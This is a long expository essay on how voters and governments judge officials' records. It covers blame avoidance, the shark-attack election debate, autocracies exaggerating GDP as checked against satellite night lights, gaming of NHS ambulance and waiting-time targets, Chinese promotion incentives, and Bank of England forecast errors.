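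Legislators have a reason to announce spending often. In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012) combined experiments with data on legislators' messages and found that constituents responded more to the number of announcements than to the amount of money claimed. A member who announces ten grants of $100,000 may therefore gain more support than one who announces a single grant of $10 million, even though the ten grants total only $1 million.

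Gerber, Patashnik and Tucker (2022) point out that voters may lack the context to judge the size of a grant, rather than being indifferent to it. Someone who reads that the local fire department received $80,000 doesn't know whether the next district received $8,000 or $800,000. If so, newspapers could help by printing the average grant alongside the announcement.

In 1986 the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose a policy helps 60% of voters and harms the other 40% by the same amount. If one in 20 of the winners starts supporting the government and one in ten of the losers stops, the government gains 3% of the electorate and loses 4%. The government then has a reason to drop the policy or make sure somebody else takes the blame.

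Christopher Hood, who studies public administration, describes several ways governments avoid blame in *The Blame Game*. One is to delegate an unpopular decision. In 1988 Congress let an independent commission choose which military bases to close, and allowed itself only to accept or reject the whole list. Members could then protest against a closure in their own district while letting it happen, so anyone who judged them by their speeches would have misread their record.

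Officials can also avoid blame when nobody is clearly in charge, whether or not anyone planned it that way. The Select Committee found that responsibility for operating and maintaining the New Orleans levees was diffuse.

Politicians can avoid blame for an unpopular decision by delaying its effects until voters may have forgotten who made it. A 1983 law raised the American retirement age, but only for people who would turn 62 in 2000 or later, after eight more congressional elections. Politicians can also release bad news when people are distracted. On 11 September 2001, soon after the attacks on New York, a British government adviser, Jo Moore, wrote in an email that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Journalists obtained the email, and it caused a scandal.

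### Disaster relief and shark attacks

Voters can also reward the wrong policy. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet they estimate that a dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. The savings may come under a later president, and prevented damage is hard to show to voters. Between 1988 and 2012, American spending on relief grew thirteenfold.

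The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public support for preparation than legislators expected. The two findings can both be true, because a survey reminds people that preparation is an option, whereas in an election they may not know whether the president prepared. Politicians who prepared well might earn more credit if they announced their preparations as often as they announce grants.

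The best-known claim about irrational voters is that they punished President Woodrow Wilson in November 1916 for shark attacks that had killed four people in New Jersey that July. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who made the claim, estimated that he lost more than three percentage points in the affected counties, according to Salon (2022), and about ten points in beach communities, according to the history website Bunk. Wilson could not have prevented the attacks, so if Achen and Bartels are right, voters don't even roughly distinguish a ruler's contribution from bad luck.

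Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected records of every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012. They found that the attacks had no systematic effect on the vote. The New Jersey result also became smaller and weaker when they analysed it in other reasonable ways.

One problem is that neighbouring coastal counties often swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* reports that Achen and Bartels had calculated a P value of about 0.01, but Fowler and Hall, allowing for this, put it at about 0.32, so an effect that large would appear by chance nearly one time in three.

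In their reply, Achen and Bartels (2018) say they never claimed that shark attacks generally influence presidential elections, so the other attacks are irrelevant. That is a fair answer to the national analysis, but their case then rests on one election in a few neighbouring places. The evidence is too weak to show that voters punished Wilson for the shark attacks.

The Journal of Politics blog's *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* describes similar doubts about football results. It also points out that an event can reasonably affect an election even if no politician caused it. Bush did not cause Katrina, but the response gave voters evidence about his administration. Healy and Malhotra's finding is more worrying than the one about sharks, because it concerns decisions that presidents control.

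### Autocracies and night-time light

These methods all influence how people interpret a result, but an autocrat may also be able to change the reported result itself. Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 Soviet census because it disliked their findings, an example the Becker Friedman Institute gives in its summary of research by the economist Luis Martinez.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with the light that satellites recorded at night. Places generally get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't easily fake the light. Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. From this gap, Martinez estimates that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true 2% becomes 2.7%.

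After 20 years at those rates, the economy would be 49% larger, but the government would report that it was 70% larger. Because the exaggeration is in the same direction every year, it accumulates over a long reign instead of cancelling out as random noise would.

The method assumes that light increases with true growth in the same way in both kinds of country. Autocracies might have more industries that produce a lot of value and little light. Martinez checked many such differences, including economic structure, and the gap remained. Other patterns point to exaggeration. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocracies inflate figures for public investment and government spending, but not for trade, which other countries can check against their own records. In an early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found a larger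 gap before elections and after countries became ineligible for foreign aid, when they no longer gained from looking poor. In that draft, the gap was also smaller where countries had an elected legislature or an independent central bank, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018).

The satellite data are imperfect too. The economist John Gibson notes that the older data, which Martinez used, are blurred and have a maximum brightness. A city already at the maximum can't appear any brighter as it grows, so honestly reported growth there may look exaggerated. This would explain Martinez's result only if the problem were worse in autocracies, but many of the world's brightest cities are in rich democracies.

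By official figures, only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries were democracies, but after Martinez's adjustment, ten were. The 35% he uses is an average, however, so applying it to every autocracy would understate growth where governments report honestly and still overstate it where they exaggerate most.

### The dismissal of the American statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "rigged", as the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* records. He offered no evidence. Revisions are normal, because the bureau publishes a first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied.

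Trump first chose E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau, on 7 August 2026. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in method and that the bureau would explain it in advance.

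There is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures since the dismissal. The bureau has reported job losses in several months, and on the day of Matsumoto's confirmation it published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's firing. In October it published *Nonfarm employment little changed in September 2026*, also an unfavorable headline for the president.

These unwelcome figures are especially reassuring. Suppose a citizen thinks that a strong and a weak job market are equally likely, and that an honest bureau identifies the right one 90% of the time. A strong report should then make the citizen 90% sure that the market is strong. If the citizen suspects a 30% chance that the bureau would report a strong market regardless of the truth, the same report should make the citizen only 72% sure. But a weak report is as convincing as before, because a bureau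 that always reported a strong market would not have published it. Trump therefore made good news about his record less believable by firing McEntarfer.

The bureau has other problems that a trusted commissioner can't solve alone. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and that it had cut the sample it uses to measure consumer prices. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, so it published no rate for that month, for the first time in its history. Former commissioner Erica Groshen also fears that a government plan to weaken civil servants' job protection will cover the people who compile the statistics.

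### What audits and clear responsibility can repair

Independent statisticians can say how many jobs an economy gained, but not how many of them a president created or how much weight job growth should get compared with other aims.

Audits can show what officials did with public money, which is often easier to establish than the effect of a policy. However, an audit that finds no theft doesn't show that officials spent the money wisely. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing randomly chosen municipalities. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose audits were published before the 2004 elections with similar mayors whose audits were published afterwards. Where auditors had found two corrupt violations, publishing them before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points, and by more where there was a local radio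 station. Because the municipalities were chosen at random, this is good evidence that voters use such information.

Making one official clearly responsible for a task would help voters the way job titles helped Malhotra and Kuo's participants. Officials would also find it harder to shift blame to one another. But some tasks need several governments, and giving one of them full control has drawbacks. A president who commanded every part of the response to a hurricane might know less about New Orleans than its mayor. That president would also have nobody to share the blame with after a failure, and so would have a stronger reason to hide the death toll.

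## Performance targets in England and China

A government can make an official clearly responsible by setting a numerical target, publishing the result, and rewarding or punishing the official for it. The British government did this to hospitals and ambulance services in England in the 2000s, and the Chinese Communist Party has often promoted local officials whose economies grew. Targets produce unusually clear track records because everyone knows in advance what counts as success, but officials also change what they do in response.

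### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The American psychologist Campbell (1979) set out what people now call Campbell's law in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, a paper that grew out of a 1974 conference. He wrote that the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

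One of his examples concerns American police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many confessed to crimes they had not committed. The police figures became misleading, and justice got worse because a burglar who confessed to many crimes could be free sooner than one who confessed to only one.

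Goodhart's law makes a narrower claim. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the pattern may be real but depend on the institutions of the time. For instance, a central bank may notice that spending rises whenever bank deposits do. If it then limits deposits, people will borrow elsewhere, and deposits will stop predicting spending, even though nobody has falsified anything and the banks may work as well as before.

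Writers often treat Goodhart's law and Campbell's law as one, though Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Campbell's arguably came first. Goodhart's law explains why a figure that once identified good officials may stop doing so. Under Campbell's law, relying on the figure can also make officials govern worse.

### How a target diverts effort

A target can do harm even if every official is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) models a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible division. But if the employer pays even a small bonus for measured work, the worker gains by moving all effort to it. When the job is worthless without the unmeasured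 work, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argue that teachers might stop encouraging curiosity and drill pupils for the test instead.

Most officials care about the whole job, so a target will probably shift only part of their effort. Imagine hospital managers who each have 40 hours a week to divide between shortening waits, which the ministry measures, and keeping the wards safe, which it doesn't. Suppose that each task is worth little without the other:

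*benefit to patients = hours on waits × hours on safety*

The ministry then sets a target for waits, and each manager moves ten hours from safety to waits.

| | Hours on waits | Hours on safety | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced manager, no target | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Balanced manager, target | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Manager who neglected waits, no target | 5 | 35 | 175 |
| Manager who neglected waits, target | 15 | 25 | 375 |

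The target harms the balanced manager's patients and more than doubles the benefit to the other manager's patients. Both managers can report the same improvement in waits, so the ministry can't tell from its own figures which hospital it has helped. A target may also make people work harder. If the balanced manager added ten hours on waits, the hours would be split 40 and 10, and the benefit would return to 400. The hospital's record on waits would have doubled, but its patients would be no better off than before the target.

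Whether a target helps therefore depends partly on what officials were neglecting. English officials had a lot of room to improve, because long waits had been a problem in the health service for 40 years.

### Eight minutes

From 2001 the Department of Health published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital organisation, and it soon extended the system to ambulance services. The ratings drew on about 50 measures, but a few key targets mattered most. In the first year 12 hospitals got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system as targets combined with "an element of terror".

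The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. A chart of accurately recorded response times should slope down unevenly past eight minutes, because traffic doesn't change at that point. Some services' charts instead had a tall spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how inspectors extended the trend in calls reached between seven and eight minutes by another minute, then compared this prediction with the recorded number. The inspectors concluded that staff in about a third of services had "corrected" late arrivals. One service had a spike at every minute, but only because its staff often rounded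 times to the nearest minute.

Services also had some choice about which calls counted. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied between services from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. The worst documented harm came from diverting effort away from care that had no target, rather than from false records. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

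Patient surveys can be used to check the hospitals' own figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been seen in that time. Two years earlier, 69% had said so. If patients misremember by about as much each year, the hospitals were exaggerating how well they did but had still improved. Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the overall progress was genuine, because the government had never systematically audited the data.

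### England and its neighbours

Wales and Scotland had similar health services but did not publicly shame hospitals or threaten their managers in the same way, so researchers could compare them with England. Wales also adopted the eight-minute ambulance target for 2001. When its ambulance service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it from 75% to 65% and then to 60%, which the service also missed. In England, three of 32 services met the 75% target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05.

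Bevan and Hamblin report that the largest corrections to response times improved a service's figure by at most 6%, while some services had improved by up to 20%. Altered times therefore can't explain the largest gains, although this calculation leaves out any calls that staff reclassified. The gains were also narrow. Only one English service reached 75% of less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, within eight minutes in any of those five years.

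The evidence on hospital waits supports the same conclusion. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove anything that affected both countries equally. They found in both published and unpublished data that the English regime reduced long waits. OHE (2016), a British health economics institute, puts the fall in the share of patients waiting more than six months at about 6 or 7 percentage points. It also cites a follow-up study that found no loss of quality, as measured by deaths and readmissions.

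*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, where managers thought that missing a target would bring their hospital extra money. The University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'* summarises later research that also found shorter waits in England than would be expected from the comparison with Wales. But English hospitals gave priority to patients who were close to the waiting-time limit over those who had waited much less.

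Hospitals supplied these waiting figures themselves, so comparing countries doesn't rule out cheating in England. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three. That is worrying, but probably too little to explain the whole national improvement. Bevan, who had helped to document the gaming, took the same view in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) and answered no to the title's question. The targets seem to have shortened waits, though by less than officially recorded.

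### Promotion by growth in China

It is harder to tell what China's promotion system achieved, because China has no equivalent of Wales for comparison. Persson and Zhuravskaya describe the standard view that the ambition of provincial party secretaries helped to drive China's boom, because they serve five-year terms and know that their promotion depends closely on economic growth.

The best-known evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which studied the careers of top provincial leaders in China between 1979 and 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. *Incentive or Selection?* reports a similar pattern for the leaders of 335 cities between 1999 and 2009, where faster growth than other places significantly raised the chance of promotion.

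Later research disputes how much economic growth helps Chinese officials win promotion. In 2012 the political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu studied who rose within the Communist Party's Central Committee and found no evidence that growth helped. Ties to senior leaders did help, as did education and success in raising revenue. The economists Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim reported in 2015 that growth helped provincial leaders mainly if they had previously worked with one of the country's top leaders. Other work finds that growth matters more for junior posts than for senior ones. A plausible explanation is that the party values loyalty more as officials come closer to real power. An official's quick rise alone therefore doesn't show how much was due to growth and how much to connections.

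Many local officials behaved as though growth mattered. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that his province had faked its fiscal figures for several years. A year later, Inner Mongolia's government said that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Researchers led by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song calculated in 2019 that national statisticians had been cutting the local totals by about 5% of GDP on average since the mid-2000s. Local figures were therefore inflated even compared with the national ones, which are themselves doubtful given Martinez's satellite evidence.

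Officials can also raise growth by borrowing, and they usually move on within a few years, leaving a successor to repay the debt. Dushan, a poor county in Guizhou province, ran up debts of about 40 billion yuan while collecting less than one billion a year in revenue. Its projects included an enormous tower that stood unfinished for years. In November 2024 China's finance minister put local governments' hidden debts at 14.3 trillion yuan, or about two trillion dollars, at the end of 2023. Besides officials' ambition, local governments also borrow because Beijing requires them to pay for more services than their taxes cover.

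The party has been trying to change the incentive for more than a decade. In December 2013 its personnel department told local governments to stop judging officials by growth alone. In July 2025 Xi Jinping told a conference on cities that officials' debts should count as well as their growth figures and big projects. From February to August 2026 the party ran a campaign to teach officials a "correct view of governance performance". Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted vanity projects and hidden risks, and that Xi wants better "differentiated assessment", which presumably means judging different places and posts by different standards. The party says the campaign resolved the main problems, but it was judging its own work and offered no figures. It was also still repeating its message from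 2013, which suggests that officials had not taken it seriously.

### Ways to reduce gaming

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes between choosing measures closer to the real goal and stopping people from exploiting the gap that remains.

Using several measures can help inspectors detect false reports. If an ambulance service reports faster responses but resuscitates no more patients, inspectors have a reason to check its recorded times. But more measures cost more to collect and make priorities less clear. The star ratings used about 50 and still missed a great deal. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care. Each added measure can also be faked. When China began to count "blue-sky days" in assessing cities, about half of the cities that the economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang studied reported a suspicious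 number of days just inside the pollution limit, much as ambulance services had reported response times just inside the eight-minute target.

The form of a target also matters. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how reviewers in England replaced the eight-minute limit with a seven-minute average, based on when the right vehicle arrives. With an average, changing a time from 8:01 to 7:59 no longer turns a failure into a success.

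Random audits make falsifying records riskier, but only if somebody acts on the findings. Inspectors identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders in 2003, yet its control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Audits also take inspectors' and staff time, and they do little to stop staff from diverting effort to whatever is measured, because this leaves no false entries to find. Automatic recording can take less time. When China automated its air monitors, reported levels of one common pollutant rose by 35% almost immediately, though officials in Xi'an later stuffed cotton yarn into a monitor to lower its readings.

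Bevan and Hood also suggest keeping some details of the assessment secret until afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are working. A manager who doesn't know which tasks will count has less reason to neglect any of them. But the ministry then can't tell managers what is most urgent, and dismissing somebody for missing an unannounced standard would seem unfair. Secrecy also doesn't help with tasks that the ministry can't measure.

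People can judge some of those tasks by visiting and asking questions. Staff in American and Australian nursing homes nearly always give inspectors a useful tip. A visit to the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol in the 1990s might have revealed its high death rate sooner, because staff there were distressed by what was happening. But human judges can favour their friends, as the research on Chinese promotions suggests, and outsiders can't easily check their verdicts.

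### Records made when nobody was scoring

Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the election results, even though officials took elaborate precautions against electoral fraud and very few against a false census. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

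Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that monitoring would have worked if he had known about it, because he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, and so would probably have kept the number of deaths below the threshold. His patients' deaths stand out so clearly in the old records because he had no reason then to keep the number down.

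People may keep records carelessly if nobody uses them, and those being measured may not try very hard, as Tetlock's anonymous experts probably didn't. Such records show what people do when left alone, rather than what they can achieve, or appear to achieve, when their jobs depend on meeting a target for one number. The London Ambulance Service raised the share of its responses made within eight minutes from 40% to 75%, which is fairly good evidence that its managers could speed up ambulances but weak evidence of how well they would run a hospital.

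For the same reason, anyone judging whether a Chinese mayor governed well should begin with figures that did not count towards promotion, such as the debts left to the next mayor. If Beijing starts to count debts towards promotion, as Xi has asked, mayors will have a stronger reason to hide them.

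## Central banks and their inflation records

Central banks also work to a numerical target, but their officials would find it hard to falsify the result, because a separate statistics office usually measures inflation. An independent central bank sets interest rates without the government's permission, so its officials are probably the nearest thing modern democracies have to expert rulers. They are also the easiest to score. The British government tells the Bank of England to keep inflation at 2%. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee vote on interest rates eight times a year and publish quarterly forecasts covering the next three years.

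The US Federal Reserve is a little harder to judge. Congress tells it to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, without saying which matters more. The Fed chose its own 2% inflation target in 2012. In August 2020 it added that after a period of low inflation it would aim for "moderately" more than 2% for a while. When inflation passed 2% the next spring, outsiders could not tell at first whether the Fed was meeting its target. The Fed dropped this policy in 2025.

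### The forecasts of 2021

In June 2021 the Fed's policymakers expected American inflation to be close to 2% in 2022. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at 4% that winter and then fall gradually towards 2%.

| | Expected in mid-2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British inflation, last quarter of 2022 | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| Rise in the British interest rate | 0.45 points | 5.15 points |
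| American inflation, 2022 | 2.1% | about 5.9% |
| American interest rate, end of 2022 | 0.1% | 4.4% |

The American forecasts are medians of individual policymakers' projections. The British figures come from the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). The report's figure of 0.45 points is what financial markets expected, and the Bank assumed the markets were right.

One bad forecast proves little, so the Bank's staff also calculated two averages over many forecasts:

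*typical error = √(average of (outcome − forecast)²)*

*bias = average of (outcome − forecast)*

If inflation is four points above one forecast and four points below the next, the typical error is four points and the bias is zero. If it is four points above both forecasts, the typical error and the bias are each four points.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Bank's two-year inflation forecasts had a typical error of 0.6 points and a bias of only 0.1. For 2022 to 2025, the typical error was 4.9 and the bias was 3.9. Bias, the tendency to miss in the same direction, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the squared error in the later period, since 3.9² is 63% of 4.9².

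In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) blame the Bank's errors partly on slow reactions. They argue that a series of large misses in the same direction contained enough information to correct the next forecast. But they tested their method on years whose outcomes they already knew. Forecasters who revise their view of the trend after every few misses will also sometimes react to a change that hasn't happened.

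Bias is also weaker evidence because the forecasts overlap. A single shock in early 2022 could throw off every forecast made in the previous two years. The Bank's staff had only 13 one-year forecasts and five three-year forecasts to study from the period since August 2021, which would be very few even if they didn't overlap. A simple statistical rule that predicts inflation from its past values had the same two-year bias as the Bank and a larger one-year bias (3.3 points against 1.9).

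### The Bernanke review

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, to review the Bank's forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts with those of other central banks and of outside forecasters of the British economy.

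| Forecaster | Typical error, 2015–19 | Typical error, mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway's central bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's central bank | 0.38 | 5.01 |

Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank for criticism. The fairest comparison is with outside forecasters, since they were predicting the same number for the same country. Their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. But forecasters who read one another's work and use similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Bernanke accepted that if poor methods caused the errors, central banks in general shared those methods.

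Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was one of the few people who warned of high inflation. In February 2021 he wrote that President Biden's stimulus might set off inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. But that record would have been a poor reason to trust his next forecast. In June 2022 he said that containing inflation would take about five years of unemployment above 5%. By the end of 2023 inflation on the Fed's preferred measure was below 3%, and unemployment had stayed below 4%.

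Bernanke criticised the Bank's tools more than its results. Some of its software was out of date, staff often had to copy results from one model to another by hand, and they had too little time to maintain the models. They usually built each forecast by adjusting the previous one and used their own judgement to cover up problems in the models, and both habits could hide a real change in the economy.

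The Bank promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. By 2026 it had improved how its main model handles energy prices and made more use of alternative scenarios. It had also published its past forecasts and the code for scoring them, which makes it easier for outsiders to judge its accuracy. The Bank also changed the forecast's status from the committee's "best collective judgement" to a "reasonable baseline" that a majority accepts, so a committee member can now disown a bad forecast more easily.

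Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collected responses to the review from economists who follow the Bank of England. One of them, Robert Wood, called it "a huge missed opportunity". Bernanke, a former central banker, may also have been too kind to other central bankers. However, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found, as the review had, that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate by the standard of common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

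### Forecast errors and policy errors

A central bank can forecast badly and still choose sensible interest rates. The accuracy of its forecasts also depends on what it does next. If a bank expects 6% inflation, raises interest rates and gets 2%, its forecast was four points too high because its policy worked.

The Bank of England partly avoids this problem by forecasting what will happen if interest rates, energy prices and government policy follow a stated path. But the committee may not expect them to follow that path. In February 2021 the Bank forecast unemployment on the assumption that the government would end its wage support for furloughed workers as scheduled, although most people expected an extension. The government soon announced one, and unemployment was lower than forecast. Nobody can check whether the Bank was right about what would have happened without the extension.

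Inflation at the end of 2022 was 8.2 percentage points higher than the Bank had forecast in August 2021. To work out why, the Bank's staff recalculated the forecast using actual energy prices, then estimated the effect of other import prices.

| Cause | Share of the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 |
| Other import prices, with their usual effect | nearly 1 |
| A larger and faster effect of import prices than usual | about 2 |
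| Everything else | about 1 |

The Bank could not have foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which pushed energy prices up further. The two points in the third row reflect worse on the Bank, because they come from misjudging how British firms would respond to higher costs. Energy also doesn't explain why inflation then stayed high, since wholesale energy prices fell faster than the Bank expected after their peak, yet inflation kept exceeding the Bank's two-year forecasts.

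Bernanke and the economist Olivier Blanchard studied the causes with a model in which wages, prices and expected inflation all affect one another. They fed it data on energy and food prices, shortages (measured by how often people searched for the word on Google) and job vacancies per unemployed worker. In the United States, energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the initial surge. The tight labour market contributed little at first, but its effects lasted longer. Jonathan Haskel, Josh Martin and Lennart Brandt adapted the model to Britain and found similar causes, plus weak productivity. They estimated that inflation feeding into wages and back into prices added nearly one percentage point to inflation in late 2023.

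Central banks may still bear some blame for the inflation in this breakdown. The model treats a shortage of cars as an outside shock, but shortages also depend on how much people want to buy, and low interest rates encourage them to buy more. Bernanke and Blanchard themselves say that high commodity prices partly reflected strong demand.

Measuring the policy error requires an estimate of what inflation would have been with different interest rates. Suppose each extra point on interest rates lowers inflation by half a point a year later. If the Bank had raised rates by two points in the autumn of 2021, inflation at the end of 2022 would have been 9.8% instead of 10.8%. Keeping inflation at 2% would have taken a rise of almost 18 points, which would have caused a severe recession. On this assumption, the Bank could have avoided only a small part of the overshoot, though economists disagree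 about how strongly interest rates affect inflation.

Comparing countries helps less than usual, because the same shocks hit many of them at once and their central banks reacted similarly. The Bank of England began raising rates in December 2021, a little after Norway and New Zealand and three months before the Fed. Bernanke thinks that, with hindsight, all of them were slow. The Economics Observatory describes British policy as "well behind the curve", but adds that nothing like the inflation of the 1970s followed.

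Comparing inflation with the 2% target isn't enough to judge whether the Bank of England failed. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) explains that the government expects inflation to depart from the target after a shock, because forcing it straight back could do more harm. That is sensible, but it lets the Bank use the same defence Tetlock's experts used when they blamed an outside shock for a failed prediction.

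### Does independence lower inflation?

The case for independent central banks rests mostly on inflation records spanning decades. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation. Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent, averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so the lower inflation did not seem to harm either.

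Critics suspected that a third factor explained both central bank independence and low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they secure both an independent central bank and the political support it needs to keep inflation low. Bernd Hayo made a similar argument about the public. Many Germans had learned from the hyperinflation of 1923 to fear rising prices, and might have punished any government that allowed them, whoever set interest rates. If so, copying Germany's central bank law would not give another country Germany's low inflation.

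In May 1997 a new British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Government bond prices soon implied that investors expected long-run inflation to be about half a percentage point lower. The British public can't have come to dislike inflation more within a few days, so the reform probably caused the drop. This evidence covers only investors' expectations and doesn't show whether independence went on to lower inflation.

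Inflation targets have a similar problem. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with 13 that did not. Inflation fell further in the seven, but it had also been higher there to begin with, so some of the fall was probably regression to the mean. They therefore estimated an equation of this form:

*change in inflation = a + b × (1 if the country adopted a target, otherwise 0) + c × earlier inflation*

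Here *b* is the effect of having a target. After allowing for earlier inflation, Ball and Sheridan found no clear sign that targets helped, but with only 20 countries they could have missed a modest benefit. Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles later applied the same method to 36 emerging economies and found that targets lowered inflation. Perhaps a target helps most where people don't already trust the central bank.

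### Presidents who wanted lower rates

Laws are an imperfect guide to how independent a central bank is in practice. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but that inflation was higher where central bank governors changed frequently. Governments may also dismiss governors because inflation is already high, so the dismissals may not cause the inflation. More recent work by Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, covering 118 developing countries, does link legal independence to lower inflation.

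Turkey is a clearer case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, and he dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. From September 2021 the bank cut its main rate from 19% to 14% in four months, while most other central banks were preparing to raise theirs. Official inflation reached 85% in October 2022, compared with a peak of just under 11% in the euro area. Energy prices can't explain most of the difference, because Turkey's neighbours faced the same prices. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new team that raised the rate to 50%.

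American presidents have usually pressured the Federal Reserve in private. Thomas Drechsel collected records of meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to identify pressure in the data. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by roughly 7% over the following decade. The estimate depends heavily on Nixon's campaign, which came shortly before a huge rise in the price of oil.

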